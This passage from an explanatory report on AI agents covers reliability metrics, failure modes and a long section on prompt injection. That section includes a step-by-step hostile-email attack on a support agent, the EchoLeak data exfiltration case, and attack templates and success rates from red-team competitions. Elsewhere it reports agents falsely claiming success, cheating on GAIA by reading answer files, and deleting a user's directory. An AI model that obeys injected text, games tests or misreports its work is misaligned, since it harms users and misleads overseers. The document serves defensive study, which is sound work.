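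Models differed more in how well they handled rephrasing, with averages ranging from 0.76 to 0.96. The drops were larger on GAIA than on the airline tasks, and Claude 3 Haiku kept only 66% of its normal accuracy on GAIA. Rabanser and colleagues think this is because an airline request leads to a small set of valid tool calls, however the customer words it. A reworded research question can lead the agent to run a different web search, and any resulting error then grows.

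The team says its changes covered only a small part of what agents encounter in deployment, and other researchers have built harsher tests. Claude 3 Haiku's perfect score for rephrasing on τ-bench means only that rephrasing did not lower its success rate, which was 20.5%.

#### Predictability

Calibration, the match between an agent's average confidence and its actual success rate, improved the most. On τ-bench, it rose from 0.329 for Claude 3 Haiku to 0.890 for GPT-5.5. Claude 3 Haiku's average confidence was far higher than its success rate.

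Even a well-calibrated agent's confidence scores may not show which of its answers are wrong. An agent that is right 80% of the time and reports 80% confidence in every case is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help staff choose which refunds to check. For that they need discrimination, the chance that the agent was more confident about a randomly chosen success than about a randomly chosen failure. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing. GPT-5.5 scored 0.72 on τ-bench, up from 0.57 for GPT-5.2. There has been no clear progress on GAIA, where GPT-5.5 scored 0.76, compared with 0.80 for GPT-5.2 and 0.73 for Claude 3 Haiku.

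#### Safety

GPT-4o read the record of each τ-bench run and looked for broken rules, such as a missing identity check, a change the customer had not agreed to or a wrong payment. Assuming 78 runs per model, it found violations in 50 runs by Claude 3 Haiku, four by GPT-5.2 and five by GPT-5.5. That is a large improvement since 2024, although the counts depend on GPT-4o's judgement. Across all models, the most common violation was a wrong charge or refund.

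Rabanser and colleagues treat safety as a separate requirement and leave it out of the overall score, because an average hides rare, severe failures. Suppose the support agent behaves perfectly in 99% of cases and sends a customer's full record to a stranger in the other 1%. Even with the highest severity weight, its safety score is 0.99. Averaging that with the other three dimensions would raise the total for most agents, and good consistency could make up for leaked records.

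Even the separate safety score should be interpreted with care. GPT-5.5 scored 0.96, but its violations had an average severity of 0.6, on a scale where a medium violation counts as 0.5 and a high one as 1. A deployer would learn more from reading the five runs than from the score.

#### How far the results carry

The study uses one framework for each of its two benchmarks, and another framework could change the results. With only 26 airline tasks, small differences between models mean little. The study also sets the temperature to zero, which removes much of the randomness from a model's output, so agents that run at higher temperatures may be less consistent than those tested.

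The team also found ways for agents to cheat on GAIA. The correct answers were in a file that the agent could open, and some agents went straight to websites that host them. The team blocked both methods for the final version. Anyone comparing GAIA scores from other sources would need to check whether these methods were blocked there too.

### Does capability make reliability redundant?

Rabanser and colleagues accept that more capable models would become reliable if they never made mistakes, since a perfect agent is consistent and can correctly claim full confidence every time. But they say this argument has little practical value. Current models are far from perfect, and researchers keep writing harder benchmarks as models improve. Meanwhile, two agents with the same accuracy can differ as much as Agent A and Agent B, and an agent that scores well on a benchmark can do badly when users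 phrase their requests differently.

The tracker partly supports the objection. Averaged over both benchmarks, the four most accurate agents (about 75% to 80% accuracy) have outcome consistency between 0.81 and 0.87, and none of the other 11 scores above 0.80. Part of this difference comes from the formula, since an agent that solves nearly every task has few left on which its runs can disagree. But the objection predicts this effect, and a deployer would still benefit from it.

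Toloka's data also suggests that more capable models usually do better. *GPT-5.6 got smarter then it kept acting* reports that 11 upgrades to a newer model in the same family all improved results, while the upgrade to GPT-5.6 made them worse. Toloka reviewed 153 tasks whose outcomes had changed sharply. In two-thirds of the cases that got worse, the model wrote a wrong value, created a duplicate, or did the right thing and then kept making changes. At the support mailbox, this could mean a correct $40 refund followed by a second one. Toloka can't rule out that the provider changed how it ran the model between the two rounds of testing. Even so, a deployer has good reason to test each upgrade rather than assume it will be safer.

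Some users don't want consistency. Rabanser and colleagues give the example of a brainstorming tool, which would be useless if it produced the same ideas every time. They suggest that deployers drop or reweight the measures that don't fit their purpose. An agent that handles refunds needs to make consistent decisions, but it may not matter whether it looks up the customer or the order first.

An agent's unreliability also matters less when someone checks its work. If a programmer reads every change before accepting it, an assistant that succeeds 90% of the time can save a lot of work. Rabanser and colleagues consider the same agent unacceptable when it acts alone and nobody can predict which 10% of tasks it will fail.

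### Time horizons at 50% and 80%

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, by Ziegler, Barnes, Chan and their colleagues at METR (2025), introduced a measure of how long a task can get before an AI model starts to fail. METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, timed human experts on a set of tasks and then gave the same tasks to AI models. A model's 50% time horizon is how long human experts take on tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's was about 50 minutes, though the model may finish such tasks much sooner than a human would.

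According to Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons*, METR fits a curve for each model that predicts its chance of success from the logarithm of the time a human takes to complete the task. The 50% horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%, and the 80% horizon, which is always shorter, is the length at which it crosses 80%.

The 50% figures have risen quickly. In May 2026, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its page *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, with a horizon of at least 16 hours. METR considers estimates above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks. Few of the tasks are still too hard for the newest models, as METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) acknowledges, so the tasks show little about where those models fail.

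A model with a 50% horizon of 16 hours fails, by definition, half of the tasks of that length, so someone who hands it two days of work can't count on getting it back finished. Its horizon at higher success rates can be roughly estimated by assuming that the chance of failure is the same for every hour of work. The 80% horizon is then ln 0.8 / ln 0.5, or about 32%, of the 50% horizon, so the model would manage about five hours at 80% and only 14 minutes at 99%. METR did not measure these values. The real gap between the horizons depends on how steeply a model's success falls as tasks get longer, and it will be wider for a model that also fails some short tasks.

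It is unclear whether the gap between the 50% and 80% horizons is closing. A commenter on the LessWrong forum post *METR time horizons now 10x year* noted that the two had historically grown at the same rate. If so, models can handle longer tasks, but users who want 80% success still have to shorten the task by the same factor as before. METR's January 2026 figures showed the 50% horizon doubling every 89 days since 2024. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (UK AI Security Institute, May 2026) estimated a doubling time of 4.2 months for the 80% horizon. The two estimates draw on different models and dates, so they don't show that reliability is falling behind.

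METR chose tasks that require research or software engineering skills, so its time horizons are a poor guide to how an agent would handle refund emails. It also measures some models late and skips others. An 80% horizon is the task length at which a model's average success rate is 80%, so it doesn't show whether the model always solves the same 80% of tasks or solves each task 80% of the time.

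## What breaks when inputs, tools or other agents behave unexpectedly?

Requests, tools and models can change after testing, even if the deployer never changes the agent. Each change can break an assumption that held during testing. Some changes cause an error message, but others cause no error and the agent continues with a wrong result.

### Reworded requests

When a customer phrases a request in an unexpected way, the agent may act on one part of it as if it were the whole. Suppose a customer asks for a $40 refund on a kettle, then adds three lines later that she would prefer a replacement. An agent that acts only on the first request issues the refund and notes it in her record, so the next person to open the case will also think she wanted the money.

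*ReliabilityBench* (Gupta, 2025) tests agents on reworded versions of 20 short tasks in scheduling, travel, customer support and online shopping. As in τ-bench, a program checks the final state of each mock system. The lighter rewordings use synonyms, other date formats and a different order of conditions. The harder ones add irrelevant details, paraphrases and corrections halfway through.

Agents built on GPT-4o completed 95.0% of the original tasks and 88.8% of the harder rewordings. For agents built on Gemini 2.0 Flash, the completion rate fell from 96.9% to 88.1%, or 14 more failures in 160 runs. Each task accounts for eight of those runs, so failures on two tasks could explain Gemini's whole drop.

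Agents seem less reliable on longer tasks. When the tools worked normally, the simpler of Gupta's two agent designs never failed a scheduling task, which took about two tool calls, but it failed one in eight travel tasks, which took more than five. In Princeton's test, rephrasing likewise hurt agents more on web research than on airline requests.

Gupta advises readers to expect 70–80% success in production from an agent that scores 90% on a benchmark. The study didn't measure any agent in production, and its tests of two older models on 20 synthetic tasks are too little evidence for that rule.

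### Missing information and shifting rules

For *How Do Practitioners Build SE Agents?*, Lyu, Williams and colleagues (2026) interviewed 20 people who build software-engineering agents and surveyed 80. One interviewee explained that often only the developer who wrote an odd piece of code knows the reason for it. An agent has access only to what somebody has written down, so it may miss a reason that a human colleague could learn by asking.

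A support desk has the same problem. Staff may know that one batch of kettles has a faulty lid and refund them even after 30 days. If nobody has added this exception to the policy, the agent treats the policy as complete and refuses those refunds. Checking the refusals against the policy won't reveal the mistake. Some of the interviewed teams tell their agents to stop and ask a person when they lack information, and 83.5% of the survey respondents who rated this practice called it effective.

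An agent may assume that the rules or records it read earlier haven't changed. For example, it might look up an order on Monday, and a staff member might refund the customer on Tuesday. If the customer replies on Wednesday and the agent relies on Monday's lookup, it refunds her again.

*From Task Solving to Robust Real-World Adaptation in LLM Agents* (Pezeshkpour and Hruschka, 2026) studies both problems with a game. The agent moves around a grid, collects three key fragments and leaves through a door. It sees only the 5×5 block of squares around it. Some squares hide their contents, and some tiles follow rules that the agent has to work out. Looking further or revealing hidden squares uses energy.

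The game also changes as it goes on. Up to 20% of the squares the agent sees may be misread, up to 10% of its moves may fail, and hazards spread. Conditions shift every 25 steps, the game can move the agent to another square every 50 steps, and every 100 steps the agent's own actions become less reliable or more expensive. The instructions warn the agent that the world may change and that observations may mislead it. Each model played 50 random games at each grid size:

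| Model | 6×6 grid | 8×8 grid | 10×10 grid |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 48% | 40% | 26% |
| GPT-5 mini | 34% | 22% | 30% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 50% | 28% | 38% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 48% | 42% | 32% |
| Qwen3-235B | 2% | 0% | 0% |

No model won more than half its games. But the main experiment has no matching games without the disturbances, so we can't tell from the table how many losses they caused. The models may just be bad at this kind of puzzle. With 50 games per result, chance can also move a success rate by up to 14 points in either direction, so the differences in ranking between grid sizes may not be real.

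The researchers also tested four of the disturbances one at a time. Some seemed to help. GPT-5.2, for example, won nearly every game in which it was moved every 10 steps. But the researchers ran only five games per setting, so one win changes the win rate by 20 percentage points. The study also provides little evidence about changes in the agent's own abilities, because the first such change came at step 100 and the four stronger models' successful games lasted 23 to 85 steps on average.

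The agents' recorded moves show that the stronger models paid to look around mainly in their first few steps and then almost stopped, although conditions kept changing. A support agent would make the same mistake if it read a customer's record once and never checked it again.

### Tool errors

Suppose the payment system moves the $40 but times out before confirming the payment. If the agent assumes the payment failed, it tries again and the customer receives $80. If it assumes a timed-out payment always went through, it may promise a customer money that never left the account. The agent has to check the payment record before it does anything else.

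Gupta also tested faults one type at a time, with 80 runs for each. Agents succeeded in 79 runs with timeouts, 78 with incomplete responses and 75 with rate limits, where a service refuses a program's requests because it has sent too many in a short time. Some agents gave up after a rate limit when they only needed to wait. But the best and worst results differ by four runs, so the order of the three faults could easily be due to chance.

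*Why Agentic Workflows Fail* (Li, Bahsoon and Chen, 2026) describes another failure, in which an agent repeats a failed call without using the error message it received. The log may look much the same when the agent's request is valid but the outside service has changed. In the first case the developer needs to limit retries, and in the second to update the connection to the service.

Li and colleagues collected 1,196 failures from public discussions and code changes on GitHub, and another 397 from research papers. The GitHub failures mostly involved tools, infrastructure and carrying out actions, while those in the papers had more to do with planning and reasoning. This may partly reflect what developers notice, since a bad plan may not leave an error in the log as a crashed service does. The researchers warn against treating their figures as the true frequency of each type of failure.

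Most tool calls don't return an error. In *EmailBench* (2026), a test of office email tasks, the share of calls without a reported error ranged from 94.1% for GPT-5.5 to 99.7% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. These rates are a poor measure of whether the work was right, because a call that reports no error can still use the wrong filter, return incomplete data or change the wrong thing.

### Changed formats and misleading results

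Suppose the order system renames the status "delivered" to "completed". The support agent searches for "delivered" orders, gets an empty list and tells the customer that her kettle hasn't arrived, because it treats an empty result as evidence that no matching order exists.

*SilentProbe* (2026) found silent failures in commercial services that agents can use as tools. One job-search service accepts "full_time" as a job type, but a search for "internship" returns no results and a success code. Across seven vendors, 33 of 48 unaccepted values failed silently when the documentation stated the rule only in prose. When software could check the rule, the services reported all 112 rejected values as failures. Deployers can therefore prevent many of these errors by giving their tools a fixed list of allowed values.

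A service can also return a plausible but wrong number. *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures* (2026) measured such failures in 15 real services. Agents answered wrongly 70.1% of the time even when a warning accompanied the suspicious result. Many mentioned the warning, and their stated confidence fell, but they seem to have assumed that they had to give a number. A short instruction that allowed them to answer "cannot be determined" cut wrong answers to 18.2%, and withholding the suspicious value cut them to 1.7%. But an agent that declines to answer still hasn't helped the customer, and retrying worked better for faults that clear after a call or two.

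### Silent failure

In a silent failure, every tool call succeeds but the resulting state is wrong. Suppose a refund tool checks only that an order exists. If the agent misreads the delivery date and requests a refund for a kettle that arrived 45 days ago, past the refund deadline, the tool issues the refund and returns a normal confirmation. The log shows an ordinary refund, and the agent has no reason to recheck the date. If the tool checked the date itself, it would return an error instead of issuing the refund.

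*Reason Less, Verify More* (Reddy, Challaram and Basu, 2026) tested GPT-4o mini in τ²-bench's mock airline, where some tools carry out changes that the written policy forbids. The model attempted each of 50 tasks five times and failed 176 of the 250 runs. In 78% of those failures, the database ended up wrong without any tool reporting an error. The 78% covers every kind of wrong final state, which could include a booking on the wrong flight as well as a forbidden cancellation.

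The 78% figure comes from a small 2024 model tested on a single mock airline. In the same benchmark's mock shop, the tools enforce many of the rules, so a request that breaks one of them causes an error and changes nothing. How often an agent fails silently therefore depends on the tools as well as the model.

The evidence on a newer model, GPT-5.2, is weaker. Reddy and colleagues put automatic checks in front of the airline's tools, and these blocked at least one change in 43 of 250 runs. They take this as direct proof that the model still attempts forbidden changes, but some of the blocks may have been mistakes, because one of the four checks was wrong in 40 of the 42 cases they audited.

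An agent can also report a success that never happened, such as a refund that didn't go through. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) measured these false reports in AppWorld, a test with simulated personal apps. Among agents that announce when they have finished, false reports accounted for 75.8% of failures. Language models that judged the runs were poor at catching false reports because they treated long, complicated sequences of actions as a sign of success.

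An agent's false claims can spread into other systems. In a case from *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026), an agent was booking flights in a web browser. It clicked a button, never captured the page that would have shown whether the booking had worked, and described a reservation page anyway. It then added both flights to the user's calendar and reported that everything was done. Anyone who checked the calendar would have seen what looked like evidence of a booking, though nobody had confirmed it.

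Agents make fewer false claims of success when they have to check their work first. *Done Is Not Correct* (2026) had agents create objects in computer-aided design software. When they worked in a single attempt, they wrongly claimed success on a valid-looking object in 22 of 156 runs. When they had to measure the object before making any claim, that fell to five. They also declared only 81% of the runs finished, down from 98%, which leaves more work for people.

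Tests written in advance may not catch new kinds of silent failure. *When Errors Become Narratives* (2026) reviews eight weeks of incidents in one production system. The system's thousands of tests and hundreds of automatic checks prevented none of the new incidents, although they stopped 87% from recurring. The best detector was a person reading the output. This is only one system, but it suggests that the company with the support mailbox should have staff read a sample of finished cases, including those where nothing seems to have gone wrong.

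### Model updates

When a provider updates its model, an agent that relies on it can start to plan and use tools differently, even if the deployer hasn't changed the agent's instructions, tools or code. Lyu and colleagues call this "change nothing, change everything". Unlike an unusual email, which affects one case, an update can affect every email the agent handles afterwards.

Updates can make an agent better or worse, as Toloka's mixed results for new model versions also suggest. Even a better model can cause problems, because the software around it may still contain workarounds for the old one, which one interviewee compared to shackles. Suppose the old model often confused orders when an email mentioned two products, so the deployer sent all such emails to staff. The new model might handle them well, but the rule will keep sending them to staff until somebody removes it.

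Teams can struggle to tell whether an update has made an agent worse. An interviewee reported running the same model and framework twice and getting different scores, so he couldn't tell a design flaw from chance. If an agent's success rate falls from 90% to 85%, testers need nearly 700 independent runs of each version for an 80% chance of detecting the drop with a standard statistical test.

Lyu and colleagues recommend separating the parts of an agent that will remain useful, such as fast checks of its work, from workarounds for a particular model's weaknesses. About 68% of those who rated this advice found it effective. The study shows that builders run into failures caused by model updates, but it didn't measure how often updates cause failures or how large those failures are. Fifteen of the 20 interviewees work at large technology companies, and all 20 build tools for programmers, so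 teams that build support-desk agents may have different experiences.

### Interacting agents

A company could split the refund job among three agents. The first finds the order, the second applies the policy and the third makes the payment. An early mistake carries forward, as it does in a single agent's loop, because the later agents treat the order as already checked.

*Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) observed this in agents that estimate probabilities. Later agents in a chain gave a confident figure without checking whether earlier ones had found any real evidence. When agents instead criticised each other's answers, the pressure to agree eliminated a correct minority view. One of Lyu's interviewees described a different failure, in which a system started several thousand sub-agents that ran out of room in their context windows, lost their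 instructions and deleted a user's home directory.

The best-known classification of such failures is MAST, the Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy. Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, studied seven frameworks whose failure rates ranged from 41% to 86.7%. According to the conference version of *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, they developed the categories from 150 runs, with high agreement between the human annotators, and built a language-model annotator to label runs on a larger scale. The dataset now holds 1,642 runs. MAST has 14 types of failure in three categories:

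| Category | Share of failures | Share in an earlier version | Most common type |
|---|---|---|---|
| System design | 44.2% | 41.8% | Repeating steps already taken (15.7%) |
| Misalignment between agents | 32.3% | 36.9% | Acting against the agent's own stated reasoning (13.2%) |
| Checking of results | 23.5% | 21.3% | Approving a wrong result (9.1%) |

*Silent Failure in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) quotes the earlier shares, which come from just over 200 runs. The order of the categories did not change as the dataset grew.

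The system-design category accounts for 44% of failures, but better design might not prevent all of them. The category includes repeated steps, ignored task instructions and failure to recognise when to stop. Better design can reduce all three, but so might a better model, and the label alone doesn't show whether the design or the model caused a failure.

The shares are also largely untested on current models. Cemri and colleagues used models such as GPT-4, Claude 3 and CodeLlama, and *ToMAS* (2026) lists the same generation of models in the public dataset as of August 2026. *Superficial Success vs. Internal Breakdown* (2026) applies the categories to newer systems, but only ones that run on small open models. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) reports shares for its own agents that match MAST's for each failure type. This shouldn't count as a replication, because independent measurements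 are unlikely to agree that closely.

Other research suggests that the shares vary widely between systems. *Efficient Failure Management for Multi-Agent Systems with Reasoning Trace Representation* (2026) sorted the failures of three systems into its own categories. Incorrect code caused 48% of failures in one system and 46% in another, but none in the third, which mostly missed important evidence or queried its data wrongly. MAST also leaves out much of what goes wrong around the agents. Li and colleagues found that 63% of the failures in their GitHub collection belonged to types that MAST doesn't have.

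A deployer can avoid some of these problems by using a single agent. *Single-agent or Multi-agent Systems?* (2025) found that the advantage of multiple agents shrinks as models improve, while multi-agent systems process 4 to 220 times as much input text as a single agent. *MAESTRO* (2026) found that stronger models brought inconsistent gains in multi-agent systems, so a better model does not reliably fix a poorly coordinated group.

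But the company with the support mailbox can't choose whether its customers use agents. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) examines agents that work for different people and keep their information private. Three of MAST's failure types, including repeated steps, make up about a fifth of its failures and don't arise in this setting because they depend on a shared process. Other failures appear only when the agents serve different people. For example, a customer's agent that insists on a refund the policy forbids may be doing exactly what the customer asked, while the company's agent fails at its job if it agrees.

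## How can text that an agent reads turn it against its user?

Anyone with an email address can write to the support agent, and the agent has to read what they send. In a prompt injection, an attacker puts instructions for the agent in such a message. The attacker doesn't need a stolen password or a flaw in the payment system, because the agent already has the access the attacker wants.

### Instructions and data in one stream

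The model receives the company's instructions and the customer's words in one prompt, as a series of tokens (words or parts of words), and predicts which token comes next. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (2025), David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), explains that nothing at the token level separates instructions from data.

Developers put special markers between the company's instructions and everything else the model reads, and they train the model to give those instructions priority. But the markers are part of the same text, and the model has only a learned tendency to respect them. A payment system can reject every request from an account that lacks permission, however the request is worded. The model has no equivalent check inside it, so a new wording may succeed where the last one failed.

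Attackers often copy the markers that introduce a developer's instructions and write new rules after them. This was one of the most common methods in a large attack competition held in 2025. Another was to write text that looked like the model's own reasoning, including a conclusion that the harmful action was acceptable.

In a direct injection, the person talking to the agent supplies the hostile text. In an indirect injection, the text is in something the agent reads while working for somebody else, such as a web page or a shared document. In David C's example, a recruiter uses a model to score CVs, and a candidate hides a line in his CV telling the model to approve him. The support mailbox is open to both kinds, because a fraudster can write to it himself or plant text in a document that an honest customer later forwards.

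### A hostile email at the support desk

Suppose a fraudster wants another customer's address and order history. He writes an ordinary complaint about a kettle, then adds below it a paragraph that looks like a note from the company's systems and asks for those details.

1. The framework puts the whole email into the prompt, as it does with every email.
2. Most of the time, the model deals with the complaint and ignores the extra paragraph. This time it treats the paragraph as part of its job and requests a search for the other customer.
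3. The framework runs the search with the company's credentials. The agent is allowed to search customer records, so no check fails, and the record is added to the prompt.
4. The model writes a reply that includes the record, and the framework sends it to the fraudster.
5. The loop ends. The log shows one search and one email, much like the log of any other case.

The $200 approval limit doesn't help here because no money moved. A rule that the agent may look up only the sender's own record would have stopped the search in step 3, regardless of how the text misled the model.

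In the example above, the agent stops following the company's policy. In ordinary fraud, the agent still follows the policy but applies it to false information, as when a customer lies about a cracked kettle and the agent pays. A human clerk might have done the same.

### Why the comparison with SQL injection fails

The term "prompt injection" reminds many security professionals of SQL injection, an attack on databases that is almost 30 years old. Programs use SQL to send commands to a database. If a website pastes whatever a visitor types into a command, the visitor can type a command of their own, and the database will run it. In both attacks, a system treats text as an instruction when it should treat it as data.

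Parameterised queries completely fix SQL injection. The program sends the database a command containing a placeholder and supplies the untrusted text separately. The database has already parsed the command, so it can only use the text as a value. David C argues that prompt injection may never have a fix of this kind, because a language model has no such placeholder for untrusted text.

Using parameterised queries for every database search would not protect the refund agent from the attack above, because the search in step 3 is a valid command with a valid customer's name in it. The failure was the model choosing that name on a stranger's behalf.

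David C therefore prefers to compare the model to a "confused deputy", the security term for a program with high privileges that someone with lower privileges tricks into misusing them. Programmers can normally fix a confused deputy, but he calls language models "inherently confusable" and advises developers to reduce the likelihood and impact of attacks, since they can't rule them out. He also fears a repeat of SQL injection attacks, which peaked around 2010, when many websites relied on databases and few had protected them. It took a decade of breaches before safer defaults became normal.

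### EchoLeak

EchoLeak, a weakness in Microsoft 365 Copilot, is the best-documented case in a widely used product. Copilot answers employees' questions using their company's emails and files. In their case study *EchoLeak*, Reddy and Gujral of George Washington University explain that an outsider with no account could steal data by sending an employee one specially written email, even if the employee never clicked anything.

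Copilot looks for material relevant to an employee's question and adds it to the prompt, so an email from an outsider can end up in the same prompt as confidential files. In a blog post, the software developer Willison (2025) describes EchoLeak as an extended version of an attack already seen in a dozen products. The injected text makes the system collect private data and put it in the address of a link to the attacker's server, so the data leaves the company when something opens the link. Microsoft had a classifier that looked for injected prompts and a filter that removed links, but Reddy and Gujral show that the attack got past both.

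Researchers at Aim Labs, part of the security company Aim Security, reported EchoLeak to Microsoft in January 2025. Microsoft finished fixing it in May, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft 365 Copilot*, and the researchers published their findings on 11 June. The vulnerability's official severity score was 9.3 out of 10. The Hacker News' *Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Exposes Microsoft 365 Copilot Data Without User Interaction* reports no evidence that anyone used it maliciously, and Windows Central's *Microsoft Copilot's own default configuration exposed users* cites Microsoft's statement that attackers did not reach sensitive user data. The claim that nobody exploited it rests largely on Microsoft's word. EchoLeak is good evidence that prompt injection can work against a deployed product with defences in place, but not that it harmed anyone.

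Willison calls the underlying combination the "lethal trifecta": access to private data, exposure to text from untrusted people, and a way to send data out. The refund agent has all three, since it reads customer records, receives email from strangers, and can write back.

### What attackers achieve in competitions

A single weakness shows that an attack is possible, but deployers also need to know how often attacks succeed. Researchers measure this with the attack success rate, which can mean either the share of attempts that succeed or the share of attacked tasks in which at least one attempt succeeds. These two rates can differ greatly for the same agent.

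AgentDojo, which Debenedetti and colleagues released in 2024, was an early test of this kind. It puts agents in a sandbox, gives them tools and plants hostile text in what the tools return. Researchers can add new tasks and attacks, which is useful because any fixed list of attacks soon becomes outdated as developers train new models to resist known attacks and attackers invent others. Public competitions pay people to find attacks that work on current models.

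*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou et al., 2025) describes the largest competition for attacking AI agents, which ran from 8 March to 6 April 2025. Almost 2,000 people attacked agents built on 22 models for a share of $171,800. Gray Swan, a company that sells security testing for AI, hosted the competition, and the UK AI Security Institute and several AI developers sponsored it. Participants attacked the agents in 44 invented scenarios with simulated tools. In one, an agent assisting a medical clerk is allowed to show a patient only their own records, and the attacker has to get somebody else's. Automated judges decided whether an attack had worked, and human experts heard appeals.

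Participants made about 1.8 million attempts, and more than 62,000 succeeded, or roughly 3.4%. Zou and colleagues mainly report success per user session, which gives higher figures because one session can contain many attempts:

| Attacker's goal | Direct attacks | Indirect attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Leak confidential data | 7.8% | 29.8% |
| Carry out a forbidden action | 4.2% | 36.8% |
| Produce prohibited content | 4.8% | 15.9% |
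| Adopt a harmful objective | 7.0% | not reported |
| All goals | 5.7% | 27.1% |

Indirect attacks were far more successful than direct ones, particularly at leaking records and causing forbidden actions, the two outcomes a refund agent's owner would worry about most. Part of the gap may come from the scenarios, since participants chose what to attack and how.

Zou and colleagues then selected 4,700 of the successful attacks and ran them against 19 models. A single attack query made the models break their rules in 20% to 60% of scenarios, and ten queries made most models break them in nearly all scenarios. This was also true of Gemini 2.5 Pro and o4-mini, which weren't in the competition. The attacks had already worked at least once, so an attacker starting from nothing would need longer.

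#### The follow-up on hidden attacks

Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, report on a later Gray Swan competition with a stricter definition of success. An attack counted only if the agent carried out the harmful action and then gave a final answer that didn't reveal it. In one scenario, a user asks an assistant to check for urgent emails. Text in a marketing email makes the assistant mark a message about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of a summary that looks normal, so the user misses the deadline.

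Over three weeks, 464 people made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models in 41 scenarios, and 8,648 succeeded. Success per attempt ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. These rates can't be compared directly with the 27.1% from the first competition, in 2025, because that figure is per session. Per attempt, the average success rate was 3.4% in the first competition and 3.2% in this one. The difference doesn't measure progress, because the first competition included direct attacks and didn't require concealment.

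Attackers can eventually succeed on many tasks even when few of their attempts work. Claude Opus 4.5 resisted 99.5% of attempts, but at least one attempt succeeded in 13 of the 37 scenarios in the main results. Gemini 2.5 Pro failed at least once in every one.

Attacks also carry over between models. Dziemian and colleagues took 44 attacks that had succeeded against Claude Opus 4.5 and reran them on other models, where the success rate ranged from 44% to 81% depending on the model. In one template, the attacker tells the model that it is inside a simulation with a control panel. This template worked in 21 scenarios and on nine models with only small changes of wording, and a single participant wrote all 63 attacks based on it. An unskilled fraudster could therefore copy a method that took an expert weeks to find.

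More capable models weren't reliably safer. Dziemian and colleagues compared attack success with scores on a hard science test and found a weak correlation (−0.31) that could easily be due to chance. The developer mattered more, and the Claude and GPT families resisted attacks much better than most others. Some of the co-authors work at Anthropic and OpenAI, which make those models, but participants didn't know which model they were attacking.

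Unlike a real fraudster, attackers in this competition could read the whole conversation before writing the attack, and they knew exactly which tool call they had to cause. Dziemian and colleagues therefore treat their rates as an upper bound for single-turn attacks. The bound doesn't cover an attacker who reads the agent's reply and writes again, as anyone emailing a support mailbox can.

### Current attack success rates

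AI developers publish some attack success rates in system cards, the safety reports that accompany their models. The figures below are all for indirect attacks and come from Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5 (July 2026) and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026). The Opus 5 results are for the model with extended thinking and without added safeguards.

| Test | Model | Success per attempt | Success over repeated attempts |
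|---|---|---|---|
| Gray Swan, 1,130 selected attacks | Claude Opus 5 | 0.2% | 2.0% within 15 |
| Same test | GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.1% | 20.0% within 15 |
| Gray Swan, 1,810 selected attacks | GPT-6 Astra, with safeguards | not stated | 8.5% within 15 |
| Same test | GPT-5.6 Sol | not stated | 27.0% within 15 |
| OpenAI's automated attacker | GPT-6 Astra | 0.21% | not stated |
| Coding, adaptive attacker | Claude Opus 5 | 0.56% | 13 of 40 scenarios within 200 |
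| Computer use, adaptive attacker | Claude Opus 5 | 0.54% | 1 of 14 scenarios within 200 |
| Web browsing, professional attackers | Claude Opus 5 | 3.70% | 11 of 129 scenarios within 10 |

The 2.0% rate for Claude Opus 5 and the 8.5% rate for GPT-6 Astra come from different sets of attacks, so they aren't directly comparable. GPT-5.6 Sol was in both tests, with a rate of 20.0% in the one with Opus 5 and 27.0% in the one with Astra. Opus 5's rate was a tenth of Sol's, and Astra's was about a third. That suggests Opus 5 is harder to attack successfully than Astra, but only a test of both models on the same attacks and with the same safeguards could confirm this.

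The attackers also differ in strength. Both Gray Swan tests use a fixed list of attacks that people had already found against other models. The coding and computer-use tests use Shade, an automated tool that refines its attacks based on what works. For the coding test, it did this on older models before attacking Opus 5 in the same scenarios, while in the computer-use test it could optimise directly against the test cases. Anthropic calls these conditions deliberately generous to the attacker, since a real one wouldn't know the system so well and might be noticed after repeated failures.

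OpenAI's internal figure needs more caution because the company trains its models against GPT-Red, an automated attacker, and measures the result with tests based on it. Astra may have become especially good at resisting that attacker's style. On Gray Swan's human-made attacks, an attacker with 15 attempts still succeeded 8.5% of the time. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* also notes that such percentages describe attempts in a test environment, not the probability of a breach in a live product.

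OpenAI splits its results into direct and indirect attacks, and Astra resisted 99.99% of the direct ones. The figure that applies to the support mailbox depends on how the developer built it. A hostile email is a direct attack if the framework passes it to the model as the user's message, and an indirect one if the agent fetches it with a tool.

Dziemian and colleagues tested two Google models with 2,679 attacks that had each beaten at least one model in their competition. Of these attacks, 16% worked on Gemini 3 Pro, compared with 45% on the older Gemini 2.5 Pro.

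### From one attempt to a hundred

An email costs nothing to send, so a fraudster who fails can try again. If each attempt has a 1% chance of success and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of 100 succeeds is about 63% (1 − 0.99^100).

Real attempts aren't independent, and the measured rates usually grow more slowly. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives results from another Gray Swan test, with strong attacks on Claude Opus 4.5:

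| Attempts | Measured success | If attempts were independent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.7% | 4.7% |
| 10 | 33.6% | 38% |
| 100 | 63% | 99% |

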